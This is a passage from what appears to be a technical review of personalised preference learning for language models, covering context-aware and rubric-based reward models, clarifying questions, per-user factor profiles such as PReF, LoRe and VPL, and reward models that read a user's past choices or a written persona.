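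Guessing the context proved harder than using it. For 1,000 Arena comparisons, GPT-4 read the prompt and both answers and proposed what the voter might have wanted. With these guesses, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer had won, accuracy reached 90.9%, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the winner.

More recent evidence suggests that context matters most for style. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), LLM judges averaged 53.6% accuracy on whether a response suited the user's style, and eight of the eighteen did no better than chance. Information about the user added 10.7 points on average, still well below the 80.7% human annotators reached. Reversing that information changed accuracy by 17 points, and changing only the user's expertise changed it by 11, so the gain came from the content and not just from a longer prompt.

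### Written principles and rubrics

Work in 2025 and 2026 extended the idea to any standard that someone can write down. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to read a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, and then to reason about the responses, score them and rank them. A company could ask for brevity in a customer-service chatbot and detail in a research assistant without collecting new preference pairs for either. They trained on 150 principles and tested on 50 others. The model put 81.9% of response pairs in the right order, compared with 71.3% for their starting model, Qwen3-8B, and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. A version that was not given the principles scored 67.4%. Four language models produced the reference rankings and people checked them, so the scores mostly measure agreement with other models about what a principle requires.

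A principle can also counteract style bias. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes hard cases in which the correct answer is concise and the wrong one is detailed and well formatted. RewardAnything chose correctly in 84.4% of these cases when instructed to put accuracy ahead of presentation, while conventional reward models scored between 35% and 56%. Qwen3-8B without further training reached 74.4%, so much of the advantage comes from using a language model that can read instructions.

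A rubric lists criteria for one request, unlike a principle, which covers many. How much a rubric helps can depend on who writes it. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks for each request without seeing the responses. A request to explain blockchain to grandparents, for example, implies avoiding jargon. The 1,147 response pairs were deliberately difficult, and in many the worse response was longer, neater or more confident. GPT-5.1 judged 51.5% of the pairs correctly without rubrics, 54.6% with rubrics it wrote itself and 82.9% with the experts' rubrics. Sampling more model-written rubrics did not help. These rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and most of their items matched no expert criterion.

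Model-written rubrics can also discourage asking for missing context. One user asked what 120,000 would yield in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The expert rubric favoured the response that asked for the rate, but the model-written one favoured a response that assumed 3%. However, a senior reviewer removed subjective items from the expert rubrics, so the 82.9% measures how well a judge applies shared criteria rather than how well it handles taste.

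Attempts to automate rubric writing have had mixed results. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that models' judgments barely improved when they used principles they had written themselves, but did improve when those principles were filtered against known correct answers. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), self-written rubrics lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one benchmark from 57.0% to 50.6%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge in turn, but *Beyond Rubrics* found that the judge did better without the rubric writer. *C2* (2026) trains a reward model on both helpful and misleading rubrics. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way matched a system that used rubrics from a model four times as large.

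The gains also depend on the task. The learned rubrics of *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) scored 81.9% on requests with precise instructions, against 64.1% for a leading conventional reward model. On general preference benchmarks, though, a judge using them averaged 87.2, against 87.0 without them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) found that reinforcement learning improved a rubric writer's preference accuracy but made its rubrics less faithful. It also found that more accurate reward models did not necessarily train better policies. Across these studies, finding the standard that applies is now harder than judging by a good one.

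### Giving the context to the policy

A developer can instead give the context directly to the policy. SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2023 as an alternative to RLHF, did this with numerical attribute scores. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, developers train one model to predict these scores, use it to label a large set of responses, and then fine-tune the language model to write each response from its prompt and scores. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) gives the example "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0", which accompanies a prompt and rates each attribute from 0 to 4. A user who wants brevity could ask for a low verbosity score. The original method did not enforce the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues used in *HelpSteer2*, therefore samples several responses and trains the policy towards those that match the request.

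Scores describe a reader only crudely. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead used system messages, which are instructions that precede the conversation. For a request to write a Python function, the message might describe a reader who knows basic programming and would like to see several solutions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote three messages for each of about 66,000 requests, and a response to suit each message. Human evaluators compared Janus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these messages and responses, with GPT-4, and rated its responses as better or equally good in 66.4% of comparisons.

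Stating the preference in training helped more than tailored examples alone. On a five-point scale, an LLM judge gave Janus 4.17, but only 4.01 when it was trained on the same kind of tailored responses without the messages stating the preference. However, the evaluators used a scoring guide written for each case to judge whether responses followed an invented person's wishes, not whether they were satisfied themselves. Janus also wrote longer responses than the models it was compared with. Models adapt to some instructions better than others. When Malaviya and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suit different readers, length and level of detail were among the attributes where the quality of its answers varied most.

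### One person in different situations

A standing instruction applies the same preference everywhere. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a user's preferences change with context. One simulated user is a researcher who wants classical methods in papers with Dr. Chen and computational ones in papers with Dr. Park. Other preferences concern presentation, such as breaking instructions into numbered steps with checks along the way.

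The benchmark has 252 personas and 756 conversation histories, each with eight past sessions and a new request. In a third of the histories, the past sessions include the current context and preference. Another third add a different context in which the user wants the opposite, and the last third add an earlier period when the user wanted the opposite in the same context. The simulated users reveal their preference only by complaining about responses until one satisfies them. The tested model must then identify which preference applies to the new request.

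Kim and colleagues split the real and inferred preferences into short checklists. Precision is the share of the model's items that match the real preference, and recall is the share of the real items that the model found. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a precision of 49.1% and a recall of 64.6%; GPT-4o had 36.6% and 52.1%. When the researchers removed the irrelevant sessions, the figures rose to 69.6% and 84.5% for Claude and to 57.1% and 77.7% for GPT-4o. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst inferences, 86% took a preference from the wrong context. Seven of the ten models scored above 9 out of 10 once they knew the preference, so writing a suitable response was not the obstacle.

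These results fit the argument in *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) that extra context stops helping after a point and can then interfere. The tested models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be better at telling contexts apart. *PairPref* (2026) tests 2026 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on a similar problem. Each pair has one situation where a remembered preference applies and one where it doesn't, so a model that always uses the preference fails every pair.

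A language model wrote CUPID's personas and their conflicting preferences, so CUPID assumes that tastes change with the situation. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) provides evidence from people, who compared app designs and cited different features depending on the app. For instance, they were more likely to mention font readability for a reading app. People may therefore be unable to list their preferences in advance, because they notice some of them only when a particular case comes up.

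### Guess, cover several readings, or ask

If the context is missing, a policy can guess it, write an answer that covers several possibilities, or ask. For example, the request "How do antibiotics work?" might come from a patient starting a course of tablets or from a pharmacology student. If the policy guesses that the user is a patient, it writes a short explanation in plain language. To cover both possibilities, it adds a section on cell walls and protein synthesis. It can also ask whether the user wants an overview or the detailed mechanisms before it answers.

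To compare them, we can assign a value of 1 to a well-matched answer and 0.2 to a mismatched one. The combined answer gets 0.7 because everyone has to read past material they don't need, and a question followed by the right answer gets 0.85 because replying takes the user some time.

| Share of patients among those asking | Guess "patient" | Cover both | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
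| 70% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

With these illustrative values, asking is best when fewer than about 81% of users want the same thing, and guessing is best above that. If the penalty for asking is 0.35 instead, covering both readings is best when users are evenly split. The right policy depends on how predictable users are and how much they mind being asked, and neither appears in a standard preference pair.

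Current models ask too few clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could identify an ambiguous question when told to classify it, but rarely asked for clarification when told to answer it. The paper attributes this to training that rewards answers annotators find helpful. An annotator comparing a complete answer with a clarifying question sees only the next turn, before the question has had any benefit.

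Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, changed how annotators assign the preference. They worked with short factual questions that have several accepted answers, such as questions about "football", which means different sports to different people. Each accepted answer stands for one simulated user. The model proposes several clarifying questions, each simulated user replies, and the model then answers. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected, and a direct answer is scored the same way. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. The researchers then trained the model on these rankings with direct preference optimisation.

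The measure of success was F1, which combines the share of expected answers the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. With Llama 3 8B, a model that never asked a clarifying question scored 24.8. One that always asked scored 30.9 after training with a standard reward model and 36.5 after training on the outcomes of later turns. Labels based on those outcomes also raised the scores of two other base models by between four and five points.

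Part of the gain may come from the simulation. F1 on unambiguous questions rose from 31.2 to 42.9, although those questions had nothing to clarify. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as evidence that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated user had access to the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still have contained hints that a real user could not give.

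Deciding when to ask a clarifying question was harder than learning what to ask. A version based on Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so for 56% of users' questions and scored 24.3. Always asking scored 32.8, and asking at random equally often scored 23.4. The version's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

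Later methods reward individual questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) bases each question's reward on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. Poorly trained policies can still ask unhelpful questions. One policy in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) was no more accurate than a system that never asked (78.2% against 79.2%), and its questions lowered its reward from 0.584 to 0.486. Policies trained with other methods received rewards of around 0.9 on the same task. All three studies dealt with questions that have a correct answer. A reader who doesn't yet know how much detail would be useful may be unable to answer a question about it.

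### Disagreement among people who share a context

If missing context explains most disagreement, judges should largely agree once they have it. Malaviya and colleagues tested this by having three people judge the responses to each query, with 100 queries for each pair of models. They represented the context as answers to up to ten follow-up questions per query, and measured agreement as the share of the three judges who gave the most common verdict.

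| Models compared | No context | Judges see the context | Models and judges see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose in every row, but only the increase from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. The measure also gives high scores to weak agreement. Three people choosing at random between two responses and a tie would score 63%, and three people who all agreed on a quarter of the queries and had one dissenter on the rest would score 75%. Context did reduce the share of people's reasons that were about surface features such as style, by 5 to 7 percentage points.

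Adding context affected the models more than the judges. Without context, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest ties. When they saw the context alongside the same responses, the result was almost unchanged, at 51% to 41%. When the models also received the context and wrote new responses, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. This supports telling the policy about the reader more than it supports expecting annotators to converge.

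A defender of this view can reply that ten answers about an invented user still leave much unsaid, and that more detail would bring more agreement. That is probably true, but the added detail may no longer describe the situation. In the study of app designs, participants who paid attention to the same feature often wanted opposite things from it. Some valued images as a visual aid, for example, while others rejected them as a distraction. To predict both choices, the context would have to include who was judging the design.

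## The view that people differ: reward models with a learned profile for each user

A personalised reward model receives information about the user as well as the prompt and the response, so it can score the same answer differently for two people who ask the same question for the same purpose. This information is usually a profile, a short list of numbers that the developer infers from the user's earlier choices. Researchers who build these models believe that much of the disagreement about style reflects stable taste, and that developers should learn each user's taste instead of averaging across users.

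### The average user

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooling everyone's choices optimises a model for an average user who may match no real person. The losses accumulate across dimensions, so a user in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets an answer that is wrong on all three. Gârbacea argues that personalisation would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that people with minority tastes would gain and nobody else would lose. She holds that factual accuracy and safety should stay the same for everyone, but treats length, tone and format as clearly suitable for personalising.

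The more dimensions of style there are, the fewer users share the majority preference on all of them. If people split 60/40 on each of three independent dimensions, 22% agree with the majority on all three and 6% disagree on all three. With ten dimensions, only 0.6% agree with every majority. Real tastes are probably correlated, and few people care about ten aspects of an answer, so these figures exaggerate how rare such users are.

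A profile helps to the extent that disagreement is between users rather than within each user's own choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a player picks a response either before or after learning who will judge it. If 60% of users choose the short answer 90% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 10% of the time, it gets 58% of the choices overall. A player who doesn't know the judge can then succeed at most 58% of the time, while a player who does can succeed 90% of the time. If every user instead chooses the short answer 58% of the time, knowing the judge doesn't improve the player's chances.

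Gârbacea counts communication style among the relatively stable preferences, which would mean that most disagreement about style comes from differences between people. The same article says that tastes in formality and detail may shift with a user's urgency or emotional state, so some of the disagreement would come from one person wanting different things at different times.

### Shared features, personal weights

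Training a separate reward model for every user would take far more choices than most people will make. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that separate models needed about 25 times as many choices per simulated user to match a model with shared parts. Their method, PReF, is a factor model. In a factor model, everyone shares the same features, and users differ only in the weight they give to each feature:

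r_u(prompt, response) = w_u · φ(prompt, response).

Here φ turns a prompt and a response into a list of feature values, and w_u is the user's list of weights. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

A user with weights of 2 on brevity and −1 on formality likes brevity and mildly dislikes formality. If response A scores 1 higher than response B on both features, the reward gap is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a 73% chance that this user chooses A. Doubling the weights to (4, −2) preserves their ratio, which describes the user's taste, but raises the gap to 2 and the chance of choosing A to 88%. The size of the weights therefore describes how consistently the user acts on that taste.

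Developers don't have to name the features, because training learns φ and all the weights together from preference pairs labelled with an anonymous identifier for the person who chose. For a new user, the developer freezes φ and fits only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression, which is fast and reliable. The developer can then generate several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest reward for that user. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, the advantage over a shared reward model grew as the number of candidate responses rose towards 40.

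Three teams published this design in March and April 2025, with different emphases. Shenfeld and colleagues focused on making the training of their method, PReF, stable. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged, so the fit has no unique solution and training can drift to extreme values. PReF therefore penalises large weights. It also starts training from a singular value decomposition of a table that records each user's choice on each pair. This decomposition approximates a large table by a few patterns. Filling the table requires many people to judge the same pairs, which few public datasets offer, so the researchers mostly simulated users with language models.

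*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which rules out weights of (2, −1). To represent a dislike of formality, it has to learn a separate feature that scores informal answers higher.

Barreto and colleagues, who call their version a reward-feature model, asked how a developer should spend a budget for collecting choices. Let m be the number of annotators and n the number of choices from each. They proved a bound on how far the error measured on the training data can lie from the error across the whole population. When m is large, the bound is approximately

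√(2g(W/n + B) / m),

where W is how much the loss varies among one annotator's choices, B is how much the average loss varies between annotators, and g depends only on how certain the developer wants to be. More choices per annotator reduce only the W term, while more annotators reduce both. If W and B are equal, 1,000 annotators making 10 choices each give a bound about a third as large as 100 annotators making 100 each. The bound is smallest with one choice per annotator, but a single choice says very little about anyone's weights, so a developer who wants profiles needs several choices from each person.

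PAL, a method from 2024, uses distance instead of weights. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, borrowed the idea from the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who assumed that each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it. This suits tastes that have an optimum. A user whose ideal answer has 150 words would prefer 50 words to 400, because 50 is closer. The reward for an answer of L words is then

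−(L − 150)² = −L² + 300L − 22,500.

The constant cancels when the user compares two answers, which leaves 300L − L², a weighted sum of L and L². PAL is therefore closely related to a factor model. To keep the profile small, PAL places each user's ideal point at a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share.

### Reading a profile from past comparisons

Variational Preference Learning, or VPL, doesn't fit weights when a new user arrives. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained a neural network called an encoder to read a few of the user's comparisons and output a profile, z. The entries of z have no fixed meaning, and the reward can depend on them in complicated ways instead of through a weighted sum. Each training step works as follows:

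1. Choose a user and several comparisons that this user has already made.
2. The encoder reads them and outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of z.
3. Draw one z at random from that distribution.
4. A reward network receives z and scores both responses in another pair that the same user has judged.
5. Adjust both networks to increase the objective.

The objective, averaged over users and pairs, is

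ln σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) − β × KL(q(z given the comparisons), p(z)).

The left-hand term measures how well the Bradley-Terry model fits the comparisons. On pairs where users disagree, it can be high only if z carries information about the user's taste. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving the encoder's distribution, q, away from a prior, p, that is the same for everyone. The penalty makes the encoder less likely to memorise individuals. When the comparisons contain little information about the user, it also keeps z spread over the range of plausible users instead of settling on one. The developer sets β, which here weights this penalty rather than the penalty for changing the policy.

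In their main language experiments, Poddar and colleagues set β to zero, so their best-known results do not show that the prior helps. The objective also lets the encoder reduce the penalty to zero by giving every user the same distribution. The reward network then learns to ignore z, and VPL becomes an ordinary reward model with a single reward for all users. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this can happen when users supply few comparisons and the reward network is very flexible. To prevent it, they add an imaginary annotator who reverses a real annotator's choices, and train the encoder to account for the reversal.

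An encoder needs no fitting for a new user, but it may make poor use of a longer history. Shenfeld and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare personalised responses with those of the original model. VPL's win rate was 80% after both 10 and 20 choices from the user, while PReF's rose from 83% to 85%.

### Choosing which questions to ask

A new user has no history, so the developer has to ask them to compare pairs of responses, and some pairs are much more informative than others. Suppose the developer thinks a user is equally likely to have the profile (2, −1), which describes someone who likes short, informal answers, or (−1, 2), which describes someone who likes long, formal ones. On a pair that differs by (1, 1), both profiles give a gap of 1 and a 73% chance of choosing response A. The user's choices on such pairs therefore can't help the developer tell which profile is correct, however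 many the user compares.

Now suppose response A is briefer by 1 and less formal by 1, a difference of (1, −1). The gap is 3 under the first profile and −3 under the second, so the chance of choosing A is 95% under the first and 5% under the second. If the user chooses A, the probability of the first profile rises from 50% to 95%.

PReF automates this choice. It tracks which combinations of features earlier questions have covered, finds the combination for which the weights are least certain, and generates two responses that differ in that combination. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. VPL instead picks the set of questions whose answers should reveal the most about z. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues reached the same performance with half as many questions, but they did not test this with language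 models. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), also on robots, looks for features that earlier feedback left undetermined and directs people's attention to them.

The choice of which responses to have a user compare is likely to matter for style because stylistic features tend to occur together. If long answers usually have headings, randomly chosen pairs will rarely show whether the user dislikes the length or the headings. A pair constructed to differ in only one of these can show which it is, although it may not resemble anything the user would normally read.

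### How well profiles predict choices

The table shows how often reward models correctly predicted choices outside their training data. VPL was tested on types of user included in its training data, and LoRe on new people.

| Method and users | Choices read per user | One shared reward | Personalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL, two simulated types | 8 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| VPL, four simulated types | 2 to 8 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
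| LoRe, 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe, 20 real annotators, less training data | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| LoRe, 20 real annotators, more training data | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe, 643 real participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The design of the simulations accounts for much of the gain in the first three rows. In the first simulation, one type of user always chose the more helpful response and the other always chose the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types agreed, so a shared reward model could not do much better than chance on the remaining pairs. When they simulated users who all had the same preferences, VPL scored 77.2% and a shared reward model scored 77.0%, so the profile made almost no difference.

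LoRe's simulated users scored responses with a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. The weights were non-negative and summed to 1, as LoRe assumes. The results also depend on the implementation. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) repeated the comparison with the same kind of simulated users, and a shared reward (90.4%) scored higher than PAL and LoRe (both 89.0%), PReF (87.7%) and VPL (86.6%). Only the paper's own method scored higher than the shared reward, at 95.3%.

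Barreto and colleagues ran simulations that came closer to style. They defined 13 measurable features, including length and the number of adverbs, and simulated users who liked or disliked each one. Given 10 choices from each of 500 new users, their model predicted about 70% of further choices correctly. They also took an ordinary reward model, trained without user identifiers, and refitted only its last layer to each user. It did no better than the same model without personalisation. Training on everyone's choices together apparently discards the features on which people differ, so a developer who has not recorded who made each choice can't easily add profiles later.

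PReF's 84 simulated users each had two traits, such as a preference for concise answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the features PReF had learned, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resemble traits used to create the users. With 5 choices from each user, PReF's responses beat the original model's in 77% of comparisons, compared with 78% for VPL and 56% for PAL. The researchers then used the same features to personalise responses for 28 volunteers. After making 15 choices each, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). None of them saw responses tailored to someone else's profile, so a style that most people like could also explain the result.

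Evidence from real people's recorded choices is weaker. Three of the studies used a dataset in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. As the table shows, LoRe's advantage over a shared reward fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when both had more training data. PAL correctly predicted 59.3% of choices with one prototype, which is equivalent to a shared ideal point, and 59.7% with five. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) sorted 21 of the annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two models scored 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for a shared model. Across the three studies, the accuracy of the shared rewards ranged from 52% to 64%, a larger difference than any gain from personalisation.

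Chen and colleagues blame the data. The annotators followed a strict rubric, and the people who ran the project kept only annotators whose judgments agreed well enough with their own. This selection would have removed many of the differences between annotators. Such data therefore can't show that people lack individual tastes, though it also gives little evidence that they have them.

The largest gain with real people, ten points, comes from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which participants from 75 countries rated responses from 21 models. These participants did not follow a narrow rubric, so their ratings could reflect more of their own tastes. But LoRe had only about four choices from each new participant, and it did exactly as well on new participants as on those in its training data. Some of the ten points may therefore come from better shared features rather than from the individual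 weights.

### What a few noisy choices can establish

People don't always choose according to their taste, so a short history of their choices can mislead. Suppose 90% of users like brevity and 10% like detail, and both groups follow their taste in 73% of choices. Each user judges five pairs of answers that differ only in length. The developer must then decide whether to give each user short or detailed answers.

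| How the developer decides | Wrong for users who like brevity | Wrong for users who like detail | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers for everyone | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Majority of the user's 5 choices | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 5 choices, starting from the 90/10 split | 2% | 41% | 6% |
| 20 choices, starting from the 90/10 split | 0.2% | 6% | 0.8% |

Relying on five choices alone gives more people the wrong style than ignoring individual taste does, and most of the errors affect users whom the shared answer suited. Since those users end up worse off, this is not the Pareto improvement that Gârbacea describes. Starting from the population's split prevents most of this harm, because the developer then switches to detailed answers only if at least four of the five choices favour detail. However, 41% of the minority still get the wrong style. VPL's prior is meant to add this kind of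 caution. PReF's penalty is cruder, because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards a typical user, and zero weights represent a user who doesn't care about any feature.

Experimental results fit the general pattern. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that fitting diverse preferences with too few choices per user can be worse than fitting a single preference for everyone. When Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the choices given to VPL, it still did better than a shared reward, and longer histories of choices made it more robust. When they reversed half, its advantage disappeared.

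The example in the table is also easier than real cases, because the two responses in each pair differ in only one feature. With several features, the same few choices must determine several weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found little further improvement beyond six features with 40 choices per user.

### Tastes that the features can't express

More choices from a user do not help if the model lacks the relevant feature or, in mathematical terms, if the user's taste lies outside the span of the features. For example, a user may like humour when the model's only features are brevity and formality. If two answers are equally brief and formal but only one is funny, they have the same feature values. The reward gap is then zero whatever the weights are, and the model predicts a 50% chance for each answer however often the user picks the funny one.

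The missing taste can also distort the model's existing weights. Funny answers are usually informal, so the model will probably fit the user's choices as a dislike of formality. The policy would then give this user casual answers without jokes. Robotics researchers met the same limit earlier. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that a finite list of features excludes some possible rewards, so the choice of features strongly affects which preferences a robot can learn.

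Tastes that change with the situation cause a related problem. A user may want brief answers to factual questions and detailed ones about code. If brevity is the only feature and the user asks both kinds of question equally often, the opposite choices cancel and the fitted weight is close to zero. The profile averages over one person's situations, just as a shared reward averages over people. Because φ also receives the prompt, a model could in principle learn separate features for brevity in factual answers and in answers about code, but only if enough people in the training data make that distinction.

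The same condition applies to every learned feature, and it limits how far these methods can address Gârbacea's complaint. In the 2026 comparison with simulated users, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices by users in its training data but only 81.1% of choices by new users, while a shared reward predicted 90.5% of the new users' choices. The model is less likely to learn a feature for a taste that few people share, so learned profiles are most likely to miss the same users whom an average serves worst.

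## Reward models that read a user's past choices at prediction time

A learned profile can describe a user only through features the model already has. Developers can instead keep the user's past choices as text and give them to the reward model whenever it scores a response.

The main argument for this design is that it can handle new users and new choices without retraining. A separate copy of the reward model for each person would need retraining every few choices, and a large model trained on four or five pairs tends to memorise them. Language models can instead pick up a task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed, an ability called in-context learning. One model can then serve everyone, and a new choice takes effect as soon as it enters the prompt.

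### Past pairs in the prompt

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) treats each user as a small learning task. Each training step puts several response pairs that one user has judged into the prompt, with their labels, and adds a new request with two responses. A loss related to direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of the response this user chose relative to the one they rejected. Training on many users teaches the model to infer a user's tastes from a few choices. Like direct preference optimisation, the method uses no separate reward model, so the trained model reads a new user's history and writes the answer itself.

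A reward model can distinguish only a limited number of tastes from a short history of choices. Eight choices between two options have 2⁸ possible outcomes, so they can separate users into at most 256 groups.

Public datasets rarely contain enough choices per person for this training, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million preferences for invented users. Many of the first user descriptions were too vague to determine what the user would choose. For example, a user with no stated diet might prefer a vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o add details to the descriptions until the choices became consistent.

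On 1,500 invented users, an LLM judge preferred FSPO's answers to those of the starting model in 82.6% of comparisons. The starting model won 63.2% when its prompt included the same past pairs. Ordinary preference training without any personal history won 72.4%, so about two-thirds of FSPO's gain over 50% came from answers that were better in general. When the model described the user before answering, it won 90.3%, almost as much as a model that received the true description (90.9%). These users suit the method because their choices were made to follow from a description. In a smaller test, 50 people preferred FSPO's answers to the starting model's in 68.2% of comparisons.

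More choices do not always fix a model's errors about a new user. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, proved this for a network with one simplified attention layer, the component that lets language models relate parts of a prompt to each other. Such a layer turns past choices into a vote. Let dᵢ be the difference in features between the two responses in past pair i, and let zᵢ be +1 if the user chose the first response and −1 otherwise. For a new pair with difference d, the layer predicts a reward gap of

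(1/N) × Σ zᵢ dᵢᵀUd,

where N is the number of past pairs and U is a matrix that stays fixed after training.

The vote depends on how often the user chose in a given direction, and that frequency levels off as a preference gets stronger. Suppose each past pair differs by one unit in either brevity or formality, and a user has weights of 3 on brevity and 1 on formality. The average vote is 0.91 on the brevity pairs and 0.46 on the formality pairs, a ratio of about 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. If U recovers the formality weight correctly, it estimates the brevity weight at 1.96. A response that is 1 unit briefer and 2.5 units less formal than the alternative has a true advantage of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, but the layer predicts 1.96 − 2.5 = −0.54 and wrongly picks the alternative. Training tunes U to the population, so such errors are most likely for users unlike those in the training data.

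Sun and colleagues address this by recording how long each choice takes. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and dividing the average choice by the average response time recovers the strength of the preference. In simulations with GPT-2, using response times raised accuracy on an unfamiliar type of user from 69.4% to 87.5%. On data from 42 people choosing between foods, accuracy for new participants with 16 past choices rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. The method is harder to apply when people compare two written answers, because response time also depends on how much there is to read.

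The paper's claim that adapting from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible" is broader than what it proves. In the example above, ordinary logistic regression would recover both weights from enough choices. The limit comes from the linear vote, and deeper networks can combine choices in other ways.

### A written persona or summary

A raw history leaves the reasons for each choice unstated. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, have a language model guess the reasons and test the guesses:

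1. The model looks at a past pair, predicts which response the user preferred and explains why. If the prediction is wrong, the procedure discards the explanation.
2. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the history and keeps the explanations that best predict a few choices held back for checking.
3. From these explanations, the model writes a persona, a short description of the user.
4. With the persona in its prompt, the model searches for the past pairs that are most useful as examples.

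The persona and the selected pairs go into the prompt of an LLM judge, whose weights do not change. Ryan and colleagues tested this method on choices by 131 Chatbot Arena visitors and 723 PRISM participants, keeping only pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed strongly. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. On Arena, each additional past pair added about 0.8 points.

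With this judge, the gain comes from the past pairs. The selected pairs alone gave 62.0% on Arena and 57.8% on PRISM, while the persona alone gave 53.7% and 53.8%, no better than having no information about the user. The personas may be too generic. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o mini judged that 56% of the personas matched their own user's statement and that 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen participant's.

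A developer can also train the model that writes the description. *RLPF* (2024) rewards a summariser when a second, frozen language model can predict the user's next activity from the summary. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to preference pairs in a method called PLUS. A summariser reads the user's past conversations, with or without recorded choices, and a reward model receives the summary along with the prompt and response. The reward model trains on the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The summariser trains by reinforcement learning, and its reward for a summary is

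ln σ(r(chosen, summary) − r(rejected, summary)).

If a summary raises the predicted probability of the user's actual choice from 50% to 80%, this reward rises from −0.69 to −0.22. Training alternates between the summariser and the reward model, so the summariser learns to write summaries that the reward model can use. Without this training, summaries tend to list the subjects of past conversations and leave out the style the user likes.

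Nam and colleagues report accuracy 11% to 77% higher than with a shared reward model. GPT-4o's answers with the summaries beat its default answers in 72% of comparisons. Users can also read and correct a summary, which is hardly possible with a list of unlabelled numbers. However, some of the tests were easy. In one dataset, half the users prefer to talk about dogs and half about cats, so one word in the summary is enough to tell the two groups apart.

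### Criteria written for each request

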